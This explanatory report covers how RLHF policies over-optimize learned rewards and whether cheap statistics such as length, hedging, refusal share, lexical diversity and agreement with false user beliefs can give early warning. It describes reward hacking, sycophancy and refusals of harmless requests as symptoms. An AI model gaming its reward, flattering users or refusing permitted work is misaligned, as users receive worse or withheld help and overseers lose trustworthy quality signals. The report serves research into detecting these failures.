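# Cheap behavioral statistics as early warnings that a language model is over-optimizing a learned reward

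## Learned rewards, five cheap statistics and what counts as a warning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. They train a second model to predict those picks, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training chat assistants.

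A learned reward is only a stand-in for quality, and if training optimizes it for long enough, the predicted score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This well-known problem is called over-optimization. To catch it reliably, a developer has to keep having people, or a strong model acting as judge, grade new answers during the run. Much cruder signals are appealing because anyone can compute them from the answers themselves: their length, the number of hedging words, the share of refusals, the variety of the wording, and the rate of agreement with users who are wrong. Over-optimized chat models have shown problems on all five, but it is harder to establish whether these problems appear before quality falls or only alongside it.

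### From comparisons to a reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the recipe in a way that is still easy to follow. The researchers wanted short summaries of Reddit posts. Paid labelers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one, and the researchers released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. They then built the reward model by taking a language model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries and adding a final layer that outputs a single number.

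To turn picks into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. Every answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a judge picks answer A over answer B for a prompt x depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

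Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

averaged over all the comparisons. The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score and close to zero when the chosen answer has a comfortable lead. Since only gaps matter, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself, and a reward curve has no natural mark at which it is "too high".

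Next comes the policy, which is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy writes a response y, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score. They maximized

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

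where π is the current policy and π₀ the policy at the start. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is zero when the two distributions match, and β sets the price of moving away. The researchers gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to the kind that the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores deserve some trust.

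The penalty slows over-optimization, but it may do little more than that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied its strength in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that it acted much like stopping the run early. They measured true quality with a large reward model that stood in for people, and at any given KL distance that quality was no better with the penalty than without it. They warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

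A learned reward goes wrong partly because it is trained on limited and inconsistent labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that labelers agreed about 73% of the time and that, because of cost, most comparisons were labeled by only one of about 40 contractors. The reward model also learns preferences that readers don't share. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training against that model will favor summaries longer than readers want.

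Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward. The gold score is the best available measure of what people want, and training does not use it. Over-optimization means that the proxy reward rises while the gold score falls. The underlying behavior is reward hacking, in which a response earns reward through a flaw in the proxy instead of by doing the task better. Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy also earns high proxy reward on new prompts, so testing on held-out prompts, the usual defense against overfitting, does not reveal the problem unless the grader changes too.

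### Five counts and what they cost

Mean length is the average number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per response, measured on N prompts with one sampled response each. The training code already has this number. It is misleading if the mix of prompts changes between measurements, or if a cap on response length hides further growth. Mean length also rises in runs that go well. The policies of Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, but after a correction for length, labelers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

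Hedges per response is the number of words from a fixed list, such as "maybe" or "likely", divided by N. A plain text search can count them if it matches whole words, so that it doesn't find "may" in "mayor". The choice of list probably matters more. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), a study of AI-drafted medical notes, merged two earlier lists into one of 536 terms. Three reviewers classified 386 terms as adding uncertainty, 104 as neutral, and 46, including "definitely" and "always", as adding certainty. A count over the whole list could therefore rise because the answers expressed more certainty.

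Length also affects this count. If answers double in length and the style stays the same, hedges per response double too. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used hedges per 100 words instead, which is better for anyone who also tracks length. Hedge counts measure style, and a hedge is a poor sign that an answer is doubtful. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

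The refusal share is the number of responses that decline the request, divided by N. Measuring it requires a fixed set of prompts, with harmless and harmful requests kept apart because the developer may want more refusals of harmful requests. It also requires a classifier that recognizes refusals in different wordings. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from the course that accompanies the book, shows Llama 2 Chat refusing in 2023 to explain how to "kill" (close) a Linux process. The reply opened with "I cannot" but went on to name the commands the user needed, so somebody has to decide whether a partial refusal counts. Claude 2.1 turned down a similar request with "I should not", which a search for "I cannot" would miss.

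Distinct-n measures lexical diversity. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) defined it as the number of different n-word sequences in the generated text divided by the total number of words. Many people now divide by the number of n-word sequences instead, which gives nearly the same figure in long texts. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its distinct-1 is 0.8. Its authors wanted such a measure because, on film dialogue, four stock replies, including "I don't know", made up 32% of their baseline model's output.

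Distinct-n, pooled over many responses, drops when the same phrases recur across them. A simple repetition rate measures loops within a single response. It is one minus the fraction of the response's n-word sequences that are distinct. Both statistics change with length because longer texts reuse common words such as "the" and "of", so a fair comparison uses the same number of tokens from every checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy at some point in training). A higher distinct-n is not always better. In the 2015 paper, human judges preferred the new system to an older translation-based one whose output was more lexically diverse.

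The last statistic is the share of prompts on which the model agrees with a false belief stated by the user. In each prompt, the user asserts something untrue, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and asks for confirmation. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, so a useful control is to ask the same question with no belief attached. A model that still answers Sydney is ignorant, not sycophantic. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *Who Flips?*. They let a model answer a multiple-choice question correctly, showed it an argument for a wrong option, and counted how often it switched. They deliberately removed social pressure, so their flip rate captures giving way to an argument more than giving way to a person. A test of stated beliefs can also use the multiple-choice format, which allows automatic scoring.

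Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about a dollar, sometimes more than ten, and one judgment by a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. A model that reasons at length before grading would cost more. The approximate costs for 1,000 responses are as follows.

| Measure | Needs, beyond sampled responses | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | Nothing | Close to zero |
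| Hedges | A word list | Close to zero |
| Distinct-n, repetition | Equal token counts | Close to zero |
| Refusal share | Fixed prompts, a classifier | Extra sampling, plus up to $10 if a model classifies |
| Agreement with false beliefs | Fixed prompts with known answers, a control, a classifier | Extra sampling, about double with the control, plus up to $20 if a model classifies |
| Strong judge's grade | A judge model and instructions | Up to $10 |
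| Human comparison | Labelers, training, time | $1,000 to over $10,000 |

All five statistics cost almost nothing compared with human labels, but they save little compared with a judge model. Measuring refusals and agreement may save nothing, because the classifier may itself be a judge model. Any advantage the counts have over a judge must therefore come from something other than cost. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but carry systematic biases. A token count cannot share the reward model's bias toward long answers, but a judge model can, and it would then keep rating those answers highly.

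### The signs that practitioners list

Lambert also lists common signs of over-optimization in early chat models. They include stock phrases such as "As an AI language model" and "Certainly!", answers made uninformative by repetition or hedging, pandering (flattery, self-doubt, constant apology), and refusals of harmless requests. When optimization went badly wrong, the symptoms were cruder, such as repeated text, sudden changes of language or many special characters.

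Three candidate statistics, hedging, refusals and agreement, come directly from this list, and distinct-n should pick up the repetition and stock phrases that are also on it. Length is not on the list, but in the same chapter Lambert gives verbose, confident-sounding answers as an example of a policy gaming its reward. Since the list includes hedging, over-optimized answers apparently can either hedge too much or sound too confident, depending on the reward. An alarm based on hedge words would therefore have to detect both increases and decreases, unless its designer knew beforehand which of the two a given reward model encourages.

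Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests that this lean toward hedging may have come from the labeling instructions. Labelers were told to reward epistemic humility, so they may have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The paper does not track the behavior quantitatively.

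The list is very weak evidence of early warning because people drew it up from models whose faults they had already noticed. It gives neither the training step at which each sign first appeared nor the number of healthy runs that showed the same sign. Some entries may not reflect over-optimization, since a model that refuses too much because its developers asked for caution is doing well on the reward they intended. Lambert argues that the refusals of 2023 owed much to the developers' choices about data and to deployment settings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a deployed model.

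### Four tests of a warning

A useful warning has to come early. Its lead time is the number of training steps, or the KL distance, between the alarm and the point where the gold score starts to fall. A leading statistic moves before that point, a coincident one moves with it, and a lagging one moves afterwards. Infrequent measurements blur these categories. A team that computes the gold score every 100 steps can't distinguish a lead of 40 steps from no lead. Coincident statistics can still replace some grading with a check that takes less work, but they move too late to prevent the damage. Lead times in KL distance are comparable only within one optimization method, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

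Any statistic that drifts steadily during training will change before quality declines, so an early change is not enough to make it a useful warning. KL distance rose steadily throughout the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, but so did the number of training steps. An alarm must also be specific, meaning that it stays silent in runs where quality never falls. Suppose that 10 runs in 100 over-optimize, and that an alarm catches nine of them but also goes off in 18 of the 90 healthy runs. Two-thirds of the alarms are then false, and a team will soon learn to ignore them. Length seems prone to false alarms because it grows in good runs too.

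The warning must also work on runs that weren't used to tune it. A threshold chosen using one reward model, policy and set of prompts may fit only those. Starting levels can differ widely. Across the seven models that Nikeghbal and colleagues tested, the flip rate ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%, so an alarm set at 50% would never sound for some models and always sound for others. Measuring change from each policy's own starting point corrects for these differences, but it doesn't determine how large a change should count as a warning.

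Finally, the warning has to remain useful after developers act on it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, so much depends on how developers use the statistic. Stopping a run when answers grow too long puts little pressure on the statistic, but adding a length penalty to the reward trains the policy to avoid triggering the warning, and the policy may then exploit the same flaw in the reward in another way.

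All four tests depend on who decides that quality has fallen. Stiennon and colleagues asked human labelers, who found that summaries improved under light optimization and then got worse. Gao and colleagues used their stand-in reward model because enough human labels would have cost too much, and most later work also uses a model as the grader. This choice can determine whether an alarm counts as early or late. Suppose readers start to find the answers worse at step 700, a length alarm goes off at step 800, and a judge that favors long answers lowers its grades only from step 1,000. The alarm is 200 steps early by the judge's grades but 100 steps late by the readers'. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. In April 2025, testers preferred an update of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users.

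## Theory: why a surface statistic moves when a reward is optimized

The training objective has no term for length, hedging or agreement, yet all of them change when a developer optimizes a policy against a reward model. This happens because training makes high-scoring responses more common, and whatever those responses have in common spreads with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for this effect in an idealized version of training. The paper is about sycophancy, but the formula works for almost any number that depends on a single response. It explains why surface statistics move and shows that the movement need not have anything to do with quality.

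### The best policy is a reweighted starting policy

For a single prompt x, the penalized reward that Stiennon and colleagues maximized averages out to

average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − (1/t) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where t, the optimization pressure, is 1/β in their notation, so a large t means a weak penalty. Suppose for now that training can give any response any probability, which a real network can't quite do. The best policy is then

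πₜ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(t × r(x, y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(t × r) over the starting policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, solve this equation for r and put the result back into the objective, which becomes

(1/t) × log Z − (1/t) × KL(π ‖ πₜ)

The first term is the same for every policy and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, at π = πₜ. Training therefore keeps the starting policy's responses and changes their relative frequencies. At t = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by about 2.7, and at t = 3 by about 20.

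Now let g be any bounded statistic of a response, such as its length under a token cap. Its average under the new policy is the starting policy's average of g × exp(t × r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g gives the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues:

change in the average of g = Cov₀(g, exp(t × r)) / Z

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. The subscript 0 means that the averages are over responses from the starting policy. So a statistic rises if, among the responses the model could already give, those with higher values of the statistic tend to have larger weights.

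An invented prompt with three types of answer shows how this works. Nobody graded these answers, and the gold scores are simply assumptions.

| Type of answer | Starting share | Proxy reward | Gold score | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Good | 0.29 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Padded | 0.01 | 2 | −1 | 600 |

The reward model correctly scores good answers above plain ones, but its scores for padded answers are badly wrong. At t = 1, the covariance between length and the weight is about 43 and Z is about 1.56, so mean length rises by 27.5 tokens, from an initial 169 to roughly 197.

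The formula also applies to the gold score. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) states that the gain in true reward from optimizing a stand-in equals the covariance between the true reward and the stand-in's normalized weight. In the example, the gold score rises from 0.28 to 0.46 at t = 1, so this much optimization is still worthwhile despite the flaw in the reward.

The covariance is taken within each prompt and then averaged over prompts, so a plot of reward against length for a whole dataset can mislead. If coding questions get both longer answers and higher scores than other questions, the plot slopes upward even when length makes no difference to the score on any one question.

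Second, the statistic must be an average of something measured on each response separately. Mean length, hedges per response, refusal share, agreement share and the repetition rate within a response all qualify. Pooled distinct-n does not, because it compares responses with one another. Strong enough optimization pressure eventually concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses, which should lower pooled diversity whether those responses are good or bad.

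### Yes/no behaviors, and why the direction can reverse

For a behavior that a response either shows or doesn't, such as refusing, the theorem reduces to a comparison of two groups. Let p₁ be the starting share of responses with the behavior and p₀ the share without it. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average of exp(t × r) within each group. Then

change in the behavior's share = p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The behavior spreads exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p₁ × p₀ is 0.25 when the groups are equal and about 0.01 when only 1% of responses show the behavior. If a model never goes along with a particular false belief, training has nothing to amplify. But a rare behavior can still become common if its reward is high. The padded answers grow from 1% of responses to 10% at t = 1.6 and 38% at t = 3.

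When t is small, exp(t × r) is close to 1 + t × r, and the change in any statistic is roughly

t × Cov₀(g, r)

For yes/no behaviors, the direction then depends only on which group has the higher average reward, which a developer can check before training by scoring a sample of responses of each kind. Shapira and colleagues trace such gaps in reward to labelers who favor agreement, and derive a penalty that would stop agreement from increasing. But the approximation soon becomes inaccurate. For length in the example, it predicts a rise of 17.6 tokens at t = 1, and the true rise is 27.5.

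At high optimization pressure, even the predicted direction can be wrong. Exponential weights depend heavily on the few best-scoring responses in each group, and a group with a low average may contain some extreme scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple construction, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose half the responses to a prompt hedge, and every hedged response has a proxy reward of 1. Of the unhedged responses, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5. Hedged responses have the higher average, 1 against 0.05, so light optimization favors them, and their share rises from 50% to about 61% near t = 0.64. Their share then falls as the rare unhedged responses that score 5 gain weight, returning to 50% just above t = 1 and reaching about 3% at t = 2.

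This reversal makes hedging difficult to use as an alarm. A developer who compared only t = 0 and t = 1 would see almost no change in hedging, although the policy had changed considerably. An alarm set to detect more hedging might go off early and then stop as optimization pressure increased. The reversal also doesn't show whether quality improved, since the rare high-scoring answers could be excellent or could exploit a flaw in the reward.

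### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n selection has a similar formula. Let U(y) be the chance that a fresh response from the starting policy scores no higher than y. A given response wins only if the other n − 1 score no higher, which has probability U(y)^(n−1), and any of the n draws might be the winner. The result is

change in the average of g = n × Cov₀(g, U^(n−1))

Only the ranking of the responses matters here, so doubling every reward changes nothing. The formula also describes the actual procedure, whereas the formula for training describes an ideal that real algorithms approach. The proof assumes that no two responses tie for the highest reward.

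The three types of answer produce many ties, but their outcomes are easy to count directly. A padded answer wins if at least one of the n samples is padded, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A plain answer wins only if all n samples are plain, which has probability 0.70ⁿ. The gold score peaks at 0.79 when n = 8 and is negative from n = 69 onward. Under exponential reweighting, it never gets much above 0.50. Best-of-n does better at its peak because it removes most plain answers before padded ones become common. At n = 8, about 6% of the winners are plain and 8% are padded.

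This is another reason not to carry an alarm level over from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, even with the same reward model and prompts.

### The slope at each level of pressure

The formulas so far compare the end of training with the start. A warning, however, has to come from what is happening at the current checkpoint, so the more useful result concerns the slope. As t increases slightly, each response's share changes at the rate

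share × (its proxy reward − the current average proxy reward)

Responses that score above the current average grow and the rest shrink. Multiplying these rates by g and adding them up gives

slope of the average of g = Covₜ(g, r)

The subscript t means that the covariance is now taken under the current policy, so it changes as the mix of responses changes. In the example, good answers have a proxy reward of 1, so they gain share until the average proxy reward reaches 1, at about t = 2.1, and then lose share to padded answers.

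For the proxy reward itself, the slope is its covariance with itself, which is its variance. A variance can't be negative, so the proxy reward never falls as optimization pressure rises. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) states this result for diffusion models. In this ideal setting, the proxy reward goes up in both healthy and over-optimized runs, although real reward curves can dip because of noise or unstable training.

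The slope of the gold score with respect to optimization pressure is its covariance with the proxy reward. More pressure raises the gold score while this covariance is positive. The gold score peaks where the covariance reaches zero and falls once the covariance turns negative. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the same condition in a closely related setting. There, the proxy rises while the true value stalls or falls if the proxy's covariance is positive and the true value's is zero or negative.

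The slope of a surface statistic g is Covₜ(g, r), and the theory does not fix how it relates to the slope of the gold score. Length, for example, can be rising, falling or flat when quality peaks. It may have been rising since the first step, or it may start to change much later. A statistic can therefore lead, coincide with or lag the peak in quality, depending on the responses the policy can produce and how the reward model scores them.

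### When length warns and when it doesn't

The full course of the example is below, next to a healthy run in which there is no padded type and the other two types keep their relative shares.

| t | Proxy reward | Gold score | Mean length | Gold score, no padded type | Mean length, no padded type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 169 | 0.29 | 165 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 197 | 0.53 | 176 |
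| 1.6 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 227 | 0.67 | 184 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 254 | 0.75 | 188 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.17 | 350 | 0.89 | 195 |

Length rises in both runs, and in the flawed run it is also a leading statistic. Without padding, the average can never exceed 200 tokens, the length of a good answer, so a developer who knew this could set an alarm at 200. The alarm would go off at about t = 1.1 (a KL divergence of about 0.18), and the gold score peaks just before t = 1.6 (about 0.41). That is a decent lead time, and the healthy run would never trigger the alarm.

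But the alarm works only because the developer knows how long good answers are. Suppose there is still no padding, but a good answer needs 300 tokens. Mean length then starts at 194 and passes 200 at about t = 0.2, even though the run improves throughout. Prompts that call for detailed answers would constantly set off false alarms.

Analyzing the length curve alone can't reliably show whether a run is flawed, even though length accelerates in the flawed run and slows down in the healthy one. The curve depends only on starting shares, proxy rewards and lengths, not on gold scores. If the 600-token answers were thorough instead of padded, with a gold score of 2, every number in the length column would stay the same, but the gold score would rise throughout.

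Length can also change too late to give a warning. Suppose the bad type is flattering instead of padded, with the same share, proxy reward and gold score but only 150 tokens. The gold score follows the same path as before, peaking just before t = 1.6. Mean length rises slowly from about 165 tokens to 182 and turns down only after t = 2.1. A length alarm would detect nothing unusual during the gold score's whole decline. A count of flattering phrases might detect the problem, if the monitoring included one.

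These cases differ in whether the responses gaining share are good, and finding that out takes some grading. A developer could have people grade a sample from the current checkpoint and compute the covariance between their grades and the proxy reward. In the original example, this covariance falls from 0.18 at the start to 0.14 at t = 1 and zero at the peak, so it weakens before quality declines. It is probably the most direct warning the theory offers, but it isn't a cheap behavioral statistic. Those statistics may be more useful for choosing which responses to grade, such as the longest ones when length is rising fast.

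### From the formula to a training run

Real training departs from this picture. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, approaches the reweighted policy only if the network is flexible enough and training nearly converges. The pressure t is also not the number of training steps. Shapira and colleagues assume exact optimization and a reward model trained on unlimited data, and they warn that the approximations in deployed systems could alter the predicted effects.

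A step-by-step version avoids the assumption that training reaches its optimum. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare each policy with the one just before it. Let ω be a response's new probability divided by its old one. For any fixed statistic of the output,

change in the average of g over one step = Cov(g, ω)

with the covariance under the old policy. This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. It holds for any update, however imperfect, provided the update doesn't create responses that had zero probability before.

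The first test was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, where the reward depended on a hidden quality and never on the trait. The trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative. The second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's hint in the prompt. Only correct answers earned reward. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test, but when they were right 25% of the time or less, hints had almost no effect by the end. The covariance estimates, added up over 100 updates, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

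That experiment used known answers to check correctness, with no reward model, so it isn't a case of over-optimizing a learned reward. But it shows that an accurate reward can reinforce a bad habit if the habit earns more reward on the training prompts. Following a hint that is right half the time is more accurate than guessing among four options.

A second experiment is more discouraging about timing. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school math problems and tracked 15 internal features, which are patterns in the model's activations rather than statistics of its text. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally moved in the expected direction, but they leveled off after about three to five steps. Correctness on the training problems kept improving after that, so an early shift followed by a plateau can occur while performance is still improving. The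 changes predicted by the covariance estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed changes, but the predictions use probabilities from both the old and the new checkpoint, so they account for a change that has already happened. The researchers describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) introduced a related method, Trait Selection Decomposition, which tries to identify what drives such changes. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can compare explanations quantitatively. The team tested it across training pipelines and models. If a developer sees refusals rising, the method could help show which part of training is responsible.

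In principle, a developer can forecast how a statistic will move using only the starting policy, because the reweighting formula needs only that policy's responses and their rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used this method to check how gold reward grows with the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. For each test prompt, the researchers sampled 8,192 responses from the starting policy, reweighted them exponentially by proxy reward, and computed the gold reward and the KL divergence without training a new policy. A developer could compute mean length or refusal share from the same reweighted responses.

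This approach can miss rare responses. A pool of 8,192 would contain about 82 of the padded answers in the example, which is plenty. A type with a starting share of one in 100,000 would be missing from about 92% of such pools, yet if its proxy reward were 5, it would make up about three-quarters of the ideal policy's output at t = 3. A real run has to sample such a response before it can reinforce it, so the flaw may stay hidden for a long time before the response spreads quickly, with little for any statistic to detect beforehand.

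## Over-optimization curves measured against a gold score

The gold scores in the padded-answer example were assumptions. To find where quality peaks in a real system, researchers have to optimize a policy to several different degrees and grade its answers at each one. People did all the grading for only a few published curves.

### Curves graded by people

Stiennon and colleagues published an early human-rated curve for their Reddit summaries. They trained several policies against an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, giving each policy a different KL penalty. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the labelers' ratings first improved, then fell while the reward model kept predicting gains. The sweep included a policy at a KL divergence of about 250 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural). The final policies,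 trained against later reward models, were at only 14 and 18 nats.

Each point on this curve is a policy from a separate training run, so the curve has no time axis and cannot show a lead time in training steps.

Monitoring a run by checking whether the reward model still agrees with people can be misleading. In the same paper, the reward model agreed with labelers 69.7% of the time on pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and 62.3% of the time on pairs from the trained policy. The labelers' agreement with one another also dropped, from about 71% to 60% (the second figure has a standard error of about 6 points). The trained policy's summaries were probably closer in quality and harder to rank, so some of the drop in the reward model's agreement may have nothing to do with reward hacking.

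*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating this kind of training, includes a second human-rated curve, for general instructions. The team collected comparisons from 16 crowdworkers, trained a reward model on them, and optimized a 7-billion-parameter policy against it with PPO, best-of-n and a related method. Crowdworkers then compared the policies' answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Their preference for the policies' answers rose and then fell as optimization increased.

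The team repeated the experiment with a single GPT-4 prompt in place of the crowdworkers, both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. The fall disappeared, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. Human judges had preferred PPO, which won 55.1% of its comparisons, while best-of-1,024 won 50.7%. Yet the GPT-4 prompt's labels matched the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person's did (66%).

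The team suspected that GPT-4's labels were too consistent. Noisy human labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit, and over-optimization did seem to return when the team randomly flipped a quarter of the simulated labels. But because GPT-4 was both labeler and judge, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of cleaner labels from the effect of a judge missing flaws it helped to create. If a length alarm had been tested only in the GPT-4 version, every alarm would have looked false.

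The *AlpacaFarm* team spent $242 on human evaluation of one model, so a curve with ten checkpoints would cost about $2,400 before any repeat runs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes crowdworker comparisons of successive snapshots as a rigorous test of robustness, then presents a cheaper test. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores diverged at high rewards. They did not consider this conclusive because both reward models could share blind spots.

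### A large reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used these gold scores to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs, kept 10% of the pairs for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and graded the results with the gold model.

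These models are tiny by 2026 standards, but later studies have kept the design. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for example, used it to study whether combining several reward models reduces over-optimization.

Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold score R:

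Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each curve, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimization raises the gold score at first, and β how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. They trusted the reinforcement learning formula less near the start, where its slope is infinite.

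The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak comes at

d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak comes at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β × d

Suppose a best-of-n curve has α = 0.5 and β = 0.125. The gold score peaks at 0.5 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. The standard formula log n − (n − 1)/n, an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, puts this peak at about n = 147. A reinforcement learning curve with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 peaks at a gold score of 0.74 when d = e², or about 7.4, which is a KL divergence of 55 nats.

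The exponential makes the location of the reinforcement learning peak very sensitive to the constants. The next table shows the effect of changing β by 10% in each example while holding α fixed.

| β | Best-of-n peak (nats) | Reinforcement learning peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 4.9 | 106 |
| As above | 4.0 | 55 |
| 10% higher | 3.3 | 32 |

A developer who reused a limit of 55 nats from one run in the next could therefore stop at half the right distance or go far beyond it. But the curve is nearly flat at the top, so stopping at 55 nats would still capture about 95% of the best possible gain in both altered runs.

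The flat top also makes it hard to say when the decline begins. If u is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

R(d) / R(peak) = u(1 − log u)

whatever the constants are. This ratio stays above 0.95 from u = 0.70 to u = 1.33. Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no penalty, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold score peaks at step 1,000, it is then within 5% of its peak from about step 700 to step 1,330.

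An alarm at step 900 has a lead time of 100 steps if the decline is counted from the peak, and 430 if it is counted from the point where 5% of the gain has been lost. In the example, that 5% loss is 0.037 on a scale where individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1, so a team would need around 6,000 independent grades at each of two checkpoints for the difference to reach two standard errors.

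### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, the gold score rose further before it began to fall. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A smaller β makes the peak higher and places it farther from the starting policy. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

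More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The constants varied less regularly with the number of comparisons than with proxy size.

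Policy size had little effect on over-optimization in a comparison of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The researchers tested only two sizes and thought more careful work might find a trend.

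At a given KL distance, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold score, so the penalized runs looked better on the training curve. Gao and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty from their other reinforcement learning experiments.

Fresh labels should also move the peak. If developers train the reward model in k rounds, each with fresh labels, and α and β stay the same across rounds, the formula puts the peak k times further out in d. A second round would double the distance and quadruple the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues derived the formula for repeated rounds but did not test it, and they expected it to fail when the rounds become too short.

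Random error in the proxy would not explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy reward then raises the gold score only half as much as the proxy reward, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

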